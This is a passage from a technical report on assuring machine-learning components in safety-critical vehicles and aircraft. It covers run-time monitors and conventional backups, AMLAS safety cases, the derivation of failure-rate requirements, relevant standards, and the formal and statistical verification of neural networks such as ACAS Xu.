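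A car is harder to guard because the monitor needs to be told where pedestrians are. Given a pedestrian's position, a conventional monitor can use the laws of motion to check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit them. But if it gets that position from the same neural network as the planner, and the network has failed to detect the pedestrian, the monitor will approve a manoeuvre that would hit them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements.

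| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning with no monitor | No |
| The same, plus a conventional emergency backup with its own sensing | Yes, but the backup's interventions may be crude |
| Learned perception and planning, plus a monitor that relies on the same perception | No |
| That monitor and the conventional backup together | Yes, and the backup has to act less often |
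| Separate learned perception systems for the planner and the monitor | No |
| Two different learned perception systems that build one shared picture for both | Weakly |
| The shared picture plus the conventional backup | Yes, with better grounds to expect few demands on the backup |
| The same, plus a choice of backups for different driving conditions | Yes, if engineers can also assure the detector that chooses |

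Every arrangement that engineers can strongly assure includes a conventional backup. In a car, the backup is usually radar and emergency braking. Uber switched off the factory-fitted backup in its Arizona test car.

The learned layers in between cannot guarantee safety, but they make the backup's rough interventions rarer. Nuclear plants are already layered this way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and an assured shutdown system acts if they fail. In a car, the planner might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup cannot tell a box from a rock, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that treats every object as an obstacle could change lanes earlier.

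The backup could also vary with conditions, using radar and braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras and speed control on motorways. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising which conditions apply may be simple enough to assure. The National Academies committee is less optimistic about learned detectors of this kind, whose developers must balance missed changes in conditions against false alarms.

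### A monitor that detects obstacles without machine learning

*Perception Simplex* (2022) shows how far a car's monitor can get without learned perception. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm groups the measurements into objects without trying to identify them. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, who build on this work, give the condition under which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

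y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A low obstacle has to be closer before detection is certain, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second. It can safely drive at up to about 69 km/h if detection is certain at 40 metres, but only up to about 46 km/h if detection is not certain until 20 metres.

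The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, although this is one of the main reasons to have an emergency brake. The original monitor can only bring the car to a full stop, and it does so even for an obstacle in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues reduce this needless braking by giving the monitor information from a learned lane detector. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid monitors from using learned outputs, but Bansal and colleagues prove that a missed obstacle alone cannot cause a collision, provided that the lane detector works and neither detector depends on the other's output.

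If both detectors fail, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose each fault has an even chance of spreading to any function that uses the faulty output. The chance of unsafe driving is then 75 per cent without a monitor, 50 per cent with the original monitor, and 62.5 per cent with the monitor that uses lane information. The two detectors also read the same camera and lidar, so glare could make both fail at once even though neither uses the other's output.

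*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar protection for machines that use large language and vision models. The learned controller would run under a monitor with a verified fallback. This design has the same difficulty with perception, because the model's perception errors carry over into the description of the world that the monitor checks.

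### False alarms

A monitor could catch every dangerous action by intervening all the time, so engineers also have to measure how much useful operation it prevents. Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring this alongside how much danger the monitor removes and how much remains. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a camera system for landing aircraft. Three kinds of monitor combined removed nearly as much danger as the sum of what each removed alone, but each added monitor also reduced the system's availability.

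Winther and Fredriksen treat unnecessary interventions mainly as a reliability problem. That is reasonable for a plant that can shut down safely, but in a car they mean ghost braking, where the car brakes for no reason. Suppose the monitor in the earlier calculation stops the car needlessly once in 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a rear-end crash. That adds one crash in a million hours, ten times the accident rate the monitor was supposed to achieve. ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms, and for a car this rate belongs in the safety calculation.

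### Fallbacks that are unsafe or too limited

Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. A train can usually stop on the track, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. ASTM therefore allows fallbacks that keep a system working with reduced functions. Stopping a car is usually safe, but it was not in the Cruise crash or when robotaxis blocked emergency crews. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not detect that a robotaxi was blocking a fire engine.

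A fallback also limits what the learned component may do, because the system can enter only states from which the fallback can recover. If engineers calculate these states in advance, they must allow for the worst conditions, so the permitted range is small. Calculating them during operation allows a wider range but takes more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a compromise in which engineers prepare data on several fallbacks in advance and the system combines it with current conditions. In three test runs, the vehicle stayed within a metre of its path, and a fallback took over about once per run, for about a second at most.

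The limits are most serious when the learned component is meant to improve safety. A radar check on a learned emergency brake could block some ghost braking, in which the car brakes when nothing is ahead. It helps much less when the network misses a pedestrian. The radar must then detect the pedestrian itself, and manufacturers want the network because it detects pedestrians that radar misses.

### A partial ban or a new form of assurance

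This design can be seen as a partial ban. Rueß and Burton describe it as removing the AI from the safety-critical path. Under IEC 61508, a learned component with a sufficiently independent monitor no longer counts as safety-related. A railway could do the same under EN 50716 by keeping machine learning in basic-integrity software. Rueß and Burton think the approach suits only a small class of systems and does not support real autonomy or learning in service.

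ASTM presents run-time assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" that meets the same safety requirements with different evidence. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the FAA, say it allows aircraft to carry functions that regulators would otherwise never accept. ASTM also wants developers to be able to update the learned function after certification with few changes to the approval, which would avoid much of the retesting that retraining otherwise requires.

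The right description depends on whether the safety argument uses evidence about the learned component. If the reactor's monitor and fallback keep it below 200 °C whatever heater setting the controller proposes, the argument needs no such evidence, and the design amounts to a ban on machine learning in the safety function. The ban sacrifices little, because the learned controller still runs the plant. Winther and Fredriksen believe that most uses of AI are like this, since people usually want AI for reasons other than safety.

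The argument for the car does need such evidence, because the rate of one accident in 10 million hours depends on the planner proposing a dangerous action only once in 1,000 hours. The planner is therefore still part of the safety argument. If an update made it propose dangerous actions once in 100 hours, the accident rate would rise tenfold even if the monitor stayed the same.

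## Building a safety case for a learned component

When a safety argument depends on how often a learned component makes mistakes, engineers need evidence about the component itself. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, organises that evidence. SMIRK's developers used it for their simulated emergency brake.

The six stages of AMLAS run alongside the development of the component. At each stage the developers record their work and fill in a template for one part of the safety case. The templates are diagrams that divide a broad claim, such as "the network meets its safety requirements", into narrower ones until each is supported by a document or a test result. They also include the assumptions behind each claim. If a later stage goes badly, the developers return to an earlier one.

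The York researchers wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It covers only the learned component, so the developers must get the vehicle's safety requirements, including the tolerable risk, from a separate analysis of the whole vehicle. In the safety case, they list as an assumption that this analysis is correct.

### From a vehicle hazard to a measurable requirement

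Suppose the hazard is that a car hits somebody on a pedestrian crossing. In the first stage, engineers work out how the learned component could contribute to it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a resulting requirement, that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. This requirement would apply to any detector, learned or not. If the car also has a radar that can detect pedestrians, the engineers can demand less of the learned component. They work from descriptions of the car, the component and the operating environment, and produce a list of the component's safety requirements and the first part of the safety case.

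The neural network outputs boxes drawn on an image, so in the second stage the developers translate the requirement into properties of those boxes. In the same example, no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The network must place a pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and detect people in the defined area with at least 93 per cent accuracy. It must do so in all the lighting the car will encounter and for any pose.

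Experts then review these requirements. The developers can also simulate a car whose detector barely meets them and check whether it stops in time, which can expose a weak requirement early. This stage produces the translated requirements and the results of these checks.

Hawkins and colleagues offer these figures only as illustrations, but the 93 per cent is the one that SMIRK's developers adopted.

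### Why average accuracy is the wrong requirement

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, but as Hawkins and colleagues point out, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph. Similarly, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image at 80 metres will get more chances to detect them, but at 15 metres it may not.

An average also depends on the mix of test images. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, weights each input by how often it occurs in service:

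P(failure) = Σ P(i), summed over every input i on which the component fails

Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 1 per cent of daytime images and 20 per cent of night images. If 5 per cent of the test images are night images, its average miss rate on the test set is about 2 per cent. For a taxi fleet that does half its driving at night, the rate is 10.5 per cent.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a requirement from a safety target instead. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The aircraft's safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 1 in 5,000 taxi operations. During each approach a neural network examines 12 images, and ordinary program code confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The component therefore fails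 only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each miss has probability p and the misses are independent,

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. The result is exactly 1 in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough, provided that its misses are independent.

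They are not, as Pai acknowledges, because consecutive images show the same sign in the same light. He argues that the requirement is still valid, since he uses the assumption only to set it and wants developers to test the component on realistic sequences. But the figure for single images does not by itself guarantee the target. Three networks could each miss 10 per cent of images and fail at very different rates:

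| Images the network misses | Share of images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all images | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Every image of 1 sign in 1,000, and others at random | 10% | About 1 in 950 |
| Every image of 1 sign in 10, and no others | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Only the first network meets the target of 1 in 5,000. A safety requirement must therefore also limit how misses cluster. Burton suggests limiting the number of successive errors or requiring errors to be spread equally across kinds of input. The developers of a pedestrian detector could limit the share of pedestrians it fails to confirm in time, and apply that limit separately to children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing. Showing a rate below 1 in 5,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure, by the formula for failure-free trials, and each group with its own limit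 needs another 15,000.

Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, and he says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic. A false warning may only distract a pilot, but in a car a false detection could trigger braking when nothing is there. An automatic pedestrian braking system therefore also needs a limit on false detections. The two limits are hard to meet together, because confirming a pedestrian after fewer detections catches more real pedestrians but also accepts more false detections.

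### Data, training, verification and deployment

In the third stage of AMLAS, developers write requirements for the data. The images must be relevant, so a car's detector should not be trained on aerial photographs. The labels must be accurate and follow a fixed rule, such as marking a pedestrian's position at the part of the body closest to the road. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical model that made 30 per cent fewer errors once eye specialists settled its labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. The data must also be balanced. As a counterexample, Hawkins and colleagues give a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men.

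Completeness is harder to achieve. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a stop-sign detector. It lists six conditions that affect the detector, such as rain, fog and glare, each with three or four levels, and requires images of every viable combination. There are up to 1,728 combinations, although some cannot occur.

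The illustrative dataset does not meet all its requirements at first. Its images come from Germany, so the developers remove those with signs that British roads do not use. It also has too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. AMLAS permits such repairs if the developers record and justify them, but a network that works in synthetic rain may still fail in real rain. The stage produces the data requirements and their justification, a log of how the developers made the data, the results of checking it, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification.

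Training, the fourth stage, is partly random, so the developers usually produce many candidate networks. From those that meet the requirements, they choose the one with the best balance between missed objects and false detections. They log their choices and the internal test results.

In the fifth stage, verification, a separate team tests the component on images that the developers have not used. The team looks for difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, and may add mathematical proofs that small changes to an image do not change the component's output. The evidence consists of the test results and a justification of the verification data. Because the team collects hard cases, the failure rate in these tests does not estimate the rate on the road. Estimating that rate requires a representative sample.

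In the final stage, the developers install the network in the vehicle. The onboard computer may store the network's parameters less precisely than the computer that trained it, so the developers repeat the tests on the real hardware. They also log their assumptions about the cameras, software and operating conditions, and plan how to detect when an assumption stops being true. The evidence is this log, a report on the hardware and software, and the results of the integration tests. The developers repeat this stage whenever they update the network.

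### Experience with AMLAS

SMIRK's developers completed every stage, and their network met the 93 per cent requirement in simulation. This shows that a team can complete the method, but not that the brake would be safe on a road.

A system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer gives a better test, because it is in clinical use. Paterson and colleagues report that deployment revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a result that would pass an accuracy test. The developers then returned to the hazard analysis, as intended under AMLAS, but doctors were already using the system when the hazard was found.

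The hardest part of building the safety case for the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, was deciding what would count as unsafe. Clinicians, safety engineers and machine-learning developers worked together to define dangerous treatments and how the model could contribute to them. One danger is that the model recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers can penalise the model for this during training, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example to show how a clinical hazard can become a technical objective.

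The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to these models. Such a model generates much of its data by acting, usually in a simulator, so plans for training, testing and verification replace the three datasets. Developers must also show that the simulator is accurate and covers the conditions of use.

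Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its destination before running out of energy on at least 60 per cent of missions, and it may not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that at most 10 per cent of missions may end in a collision, but the literal meaning is different. The limit on unsafe zones allows no exceptions, so no number of successful missions could prove that the vehicle meets it. The collision and unsafe-zone requirements both need rewriting before a tester could use them.

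### Uncertainties that weaken the argument

A safety case can contain correct test results and still have a wrong conclusion. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace this problem to complex environments, limited data and complex models. They use the term "assurance gap" for the difference between the failure rate that developers estimate and the rate that occurs in service.

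A scale borrowed from economics ranks uncertainties by how serious they are. The lowest level is chance, such as which pedestrians a car happens to meet. The second is uncertainty about an estimate, which a confidence interval can express. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant. The highest is doubt about whether the engineers understand the problem well enough to know what evidence they need.

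Suppose a detector correctly identifies 15,000 pedestrians in a row. Engineers can use that result to calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate, but the interval accounts only for chance and sample size. If every encounter took place in summer, the test left out people in heavy coats. Engineers who don't know that heavy coats make the network less reliable may not notice the omission. Testing more pedestrians in summer would narrow the interval without filling that gap or helping the engineers notice it.

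Burton and Herd apply the scale to pedestrian recognition and find the most serious uncertainty in the first step, describing what the network will encounter. Nobody can fully define a pedestrian, so every later claim that the requirements are complete or the data representative is also uncertain. The same problem affects a detector for unfamiliar images, because its developers must first define which images are familiar. Unfamiliar images are also rare, so there is little evidence of how well the detector works.

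One of their remedies is to simplify the task by having the car detect every obstacle, human or not. Developers then do not have to define a pedestrian, but the car may brake for a plastic bag. They also suggest restricting where the system operates and continuing to collect evidence in service. If the evidence still does not show that the system meets its requirements, the developers should renegotiate the requirements, for example by adding a second sensor so that the network does not have to be as reliable.

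These remedies work best for simple tasks. Burton and Herd cite an earlier safety case that Burton and others built for a simple learned function and regarded as convincing. It succeeded because they could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. For a pedestrian detector on an ordinary street, some claims will still rest on expert judgement. Burton and Herd want the safety case to identify those claims instead of combining everything into one confidence score.

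### Standards written for machine learning

Several standards bodies have written documents specifically for learned components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, classifies AI technology by how far it can comply with existing safety standards, and separately by how much its use affects the system. Compliance is easiest to show when a known scientific relationship explains the model's behaviour, which is not the case for a pedestrian detector. For technology that cannot comply directly, TR 5469 describes a process with acceptance criteria for each of three stages, from acquiring data to producing an output.

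TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information rather than binding requirements. Its successor, the new specification TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on it.

Carmakers have had ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on ISO 21448, since 2024. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, control its data, analyse its weaknesses, monitor it in service and present an assurance argument. AMLAS has similar steps, and York's researchers say it supported this work.

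In European aviation, "learning assurance" means planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. Under EASA's guidance, developers must also show that the model performs well on inputs it has not seen. Pai finds that the guidance does not explain how to derive a requirement on the model from an aircraft's safety target.

| Document | Main demand | What it leaves open | Status in 2026 |
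|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None; it describes risks and methods | How much evidence is enough | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions | Final wording | Part was a committee draft in April |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | An assurance argument covering the AI system's whole life | Numerical targets for a particular network | Published in 2024 |
| EASA guidance | Learning assurance for models that stay fixed in service | How to derive a model's target from the aircraft's | Guidance from 2024; formal proposals went to consultation in November 2025 |

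An industry committee with members from aviation regulators was preparing a standard for machine learning in aircraft but had not published it when Pai wrote in 2025.

These documents specify what work developers should do and record, but not what error rate would make a particular network safe enough. Omitting a rate is partly sensible, because the acceptable rate depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, but it means two developers could follow the same document and choose very different limits.

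A National Academies committee concludes that using machine learning safely in physical systems needs a new engineering discipline, and lists ten research gaps. Engineers need better tools for specifying and collecting data, and learning algorithms that stay reliable when conditions change. They also need ways to stop networks from relying on accidental patterns, and to express and check the uncertainty of complex predictions. The committee adds that general performance measures are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

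One of its proposals would also replace average accuracy in research. Public test datasets would divide a task into scenarios and specify how severe the harm could be in each. A learned component would pass only if it kept the risk below the tolerable level for every likely mix of scenarios. For example, if a fleet might do between 5 and 50 per cent of its driving at night, a network that performs poorly at night would have to pass with half its driving at night. Few such datasets exist. The committee finds an even larger gap in methods for evaluating complete systems in use, since most research tests models in isolation.

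### Objections to safety cases

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. Critics think a safety case can become paperwork that adds little to safety. The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 despite having a safety case. The official review found that people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

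Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that this can happen, but reply that a safety case should be a continuing way of thinking about risk, not just a document. This is good advice for developers, but it does not help an assessor who can judge only the document. A more practical check is to ask where each number came from. Pai can trace his 10 per cent limit to an aircraft's safety target, whereas SMIRK's developers can trace their 93 per cent only to an example, even though both figures could be entered in the same part of an AMLAS template.

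Habli and colleagues also concede that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work. Industries have adopted them because they seem reasonable. That is a weakness, but a regulator who abandoned safety cases would still need some way to judge whether a learned component's test results support its release.

Nimrod also illustrates confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long raised this objection. AMLAS addresses it partly by giving verification to a separate team that tries to make the component fail. Burton and Herd add a second argument that examines the doubts about each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning. This helps only if somebody other than the developers writes or challenges it, because developers who are overconfident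 in the first argument could be overconfident in the second.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to the hazard analysis methods that AI researchers borrow. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part could fail and the consequences. Fault tree analysis calculates how failures of parts combine to cause an accident. Khlaaf argues that both rely on random hardware failures, which engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design. In her view, calculating failure rates for a learned component does not reveal the design problems that make it dangerous.

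Pai, who uses a fault tree, has a partial answer to the objection that a deterministic network has no probability of failure. A frozen network always gets the same images wrong, but nobody knows which image will come next, so its failures in service do have a probability. He also uses the fault tree only to divide the safety target among components, not to prove that the network meets its share.

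Khlaaf is right that such a calculation cannot find hazards that nobody has thought of. A fault tree for the cancer system would have included missed cancers, but it would have included correctly identified cancers with too little tissue marked only if the engineers had thought of that hazard. An analysis of failing parts could easily have overlooked the design goal that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Khlaaf recommends analysing the whole system within a defined operating domain. AMLAS also gets its requirements from this kind of analysis. Engineers can then use a fault tree to set limits for the hazards they have found, as long as they keep looking for others after the system enters service.

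## Proof and statistical verification of neural networks

Testing shows how a network behaves on the inputs tested. Engineers can also use mathematics to draw conclusions about untested inputs, and use the results in the verification part of a safety case. A formal proof establishes that a network obeys a rule for every input in a defined range. Statistical verification estimates how often the network breaks the rule. Conservative Bayesian inference combines evidence from development with failure-free operation, so a shorter test can support a claim about the failure rate.

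### A provable property of ACAS Xu

Much of the research on formal proof uses ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the direction θ to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

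Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties that these networks ought to have. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. As a condition on inputs and outputs, it has this form:

if ρ₁ ≤ ρ ≤ ρ₂ and −θ₀ ≤ θ ≤ θ₀, then s(clear) > the lowest of the other four scores

Here s is the score, and engineers choose the limits ρ₁, ρ₂ and θ₀, along with limits on the other inputs. A program called a solver then looks for a counterexample, an input within the limits for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs within the limits. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

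### Why the number of cases grows exponentially

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z. If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once a solver has fixed the state of every neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly, but the states are not known in advance.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose output is y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Two neurons with two states each give four cases.

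| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs that fit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x from 0 to 1 | x |
| Inactive | Active | x from −1 to 0 | x |
| Active | Active | x = 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

The output equals x in every case, so it never exceeds 1. Each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on the hardest examples.

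In practice, solvers can skip most of the cases. If the engineer in the example only cares about inputs between 0.2 and 1, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so neither needs to be split. A solver calculates the range of values each neuron can take and splits only those that could be in either state. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, delays splitting as long as possible. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often narrowed the ranges enough to determine the state of all the others.

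In 2017, Reluplex needed about eight hours in total to prove the "directly ahead" property for 42 of the networks. A property about distant, slower aircraft took an average of 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found a fault in one network, which could give advice inconsistent with the original table when the two aircraft had a large vertical separation and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

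### What solvers could prove in 2026

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. They compete in an annual contest, which had 8 teams in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives the latest results. Three of the 13 tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 questions in the main contest.

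| Task | Size of network | Result of the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 300 neurons | 139 properties proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 proved out of 18 |
| Classifying small images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 proved out of 200 |
| Recognising German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | None proved and 36 disproved, out of 45 |

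The VGG-16 result shows that formal proof can answer some questions about networks with more than a few thousand neurons, although Levy and Perl write that it is intractable at that size. The VGG-16 proofs concern small changes to a photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Small changes keep most neurons' values within narrow ranges, so the solver has few states to split.

The type of network also matters. Transformers, which most language models use, contain more complicated operations, so the contest used very small ones with two or three layers that classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for road vehicles, because no tool proved any property.

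Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but they may have to give up accuracy. One contest network was trained to sort small images into ten categories while tolerating changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It classified 84 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and a solver could prove tolerance for 66 per cent. When researchers trained the same type of network to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

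### Mistakes in the solvers

Solvers are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while one early version did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug.

The organisers catch some errors by including questions whose answers they know, but some tests cannot expose a false proof. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, compared with 123 for the winner. The question writers had removed any that they could find counterexamples for, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave 10 incorrect results on other tests, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score.

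Another problem is that many solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while the computers that run the network round numbers. A network in an aircraft may therefore act differently from the network in the proof when an input is near the boundary between two decisions. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this left their proofs without a full guarantee. A solver can write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check, which reduces the need to trust the solver. Ladner and colleagues want to require this eventually.

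### RoMA: estimating how often small changes cause errors

A single counterexample disproves a property, even if the network would almost never encounter that input. A regulator who permits a small failure rate needs to know how common such inputs are. Levy and Perl propose measuring this with a method called RoMA. For one image of a pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, perhaps 1,000, each with small random changes no larger than a set limit.
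2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a standard formula and test again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images from one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then calculates how far this average could be from the true value for the category.

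RoMA depends heavily on the bell curve. Suppose the wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. But testing 1,000 copies without a failure would, on its own, only support a claim that the probability is below about 3 in 1,000. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore depends on assuming that the curve is accurate far beyond any observed value. If one change in 10,000 made the network fail, a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and the test for a bell curve could not detect it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

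Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact count, which divides the input space into ever smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For six small artificial networks, RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact answer. They could not make the comparison for ACAS Xu, because the exact count had not finished after 24 hours on any of the five networks they tried. Levy and Perl's description of the comparison blurs this by giving the ACAS Xu models as examples of networks small enough to count. An approximate counting method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gave intervals averaging about 2.8 percentage points for ACAS Xu networks, in about four hours each.

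An error of one percentage point is small for these artificial networks, which violated their property on between 11 and 95 per cent of inputs, but it is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether RoMA can measure the very rare failures that matter in aviation or driving.

The confidence values also do not always follow a bell curve. When Levy and colleagues replaced words in sentences with similar ones, the values passed the test for 82 per cent of sentences with one version of a language model and 75 per cent with another. When they introduced typing errors instead, the values failed even after rescaling, although the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact results. For such cases, Levy and Perl suggest checking every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the range of changes until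 the curve fits. If the range is narrowed, the certificate covers conditions chosen partly because they suit the method. Levy and Perl rightly want the certificate to identify the conditions it leaves out.

### The sample that the braking example would need

Levy and Perl apply the method to their emergency brake, with its limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, but only in outline, without measurements. A tester would take images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, simulate conditions such as glare, and check whether the failure rate stays within the limit. The method bounds the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of images needed:

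n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin of error and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With a margin of one percentage point and 99 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 23,000 images. With a margin of one in a billion, the number rises to 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if the network never fails. The simple formula for failure-free trials would require about 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl concede that their bound is very conservative, but at this limit it makes the procedure impossible to carry out.

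The example also compares a limit per hour with a probability per altered image, so someone would first have to work out which sequences of errors make the brake fail.

### Robustness is not safety on the road

Many of these proofs and all of the RoMA estimates concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For a network N and a starting image x₀, the requirement is

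N(x) = N(x₀) for every x close to x₀

Robustness compares a network's output for an image with its outputs for similar images. Correctness would require N(x) = f(x), where N(x) is the network's output and f gives the right answer for every image. Robustness is easier to specify because nobody has to write down f, but a robust network can still be wrong. For example, a network that labelled every image "empty road" would be perfectly robust and would be wrong whenever the road was not empty.

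gRoMA partly avoids this by starting from images that the network classifies correctly, but it then leaves out the ones it gets wrong. If a detector missed 7 pedestrians in 100 and never changed its answer on the other 93, it would get a perfect score. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, weight each error by how often its input occurs in use, as Burton does. That is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but measuring it requires both the right answers and a realistic sample of inputs.

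The changes are also much smaller than those a car encounters. One test in the 2026 contest checks whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 70 km/h moves about 19 metres every second. If a child steps out from behind a van, or a pedestrian wears a costume, the new image differs by more than a tiny amount from any image already checked.

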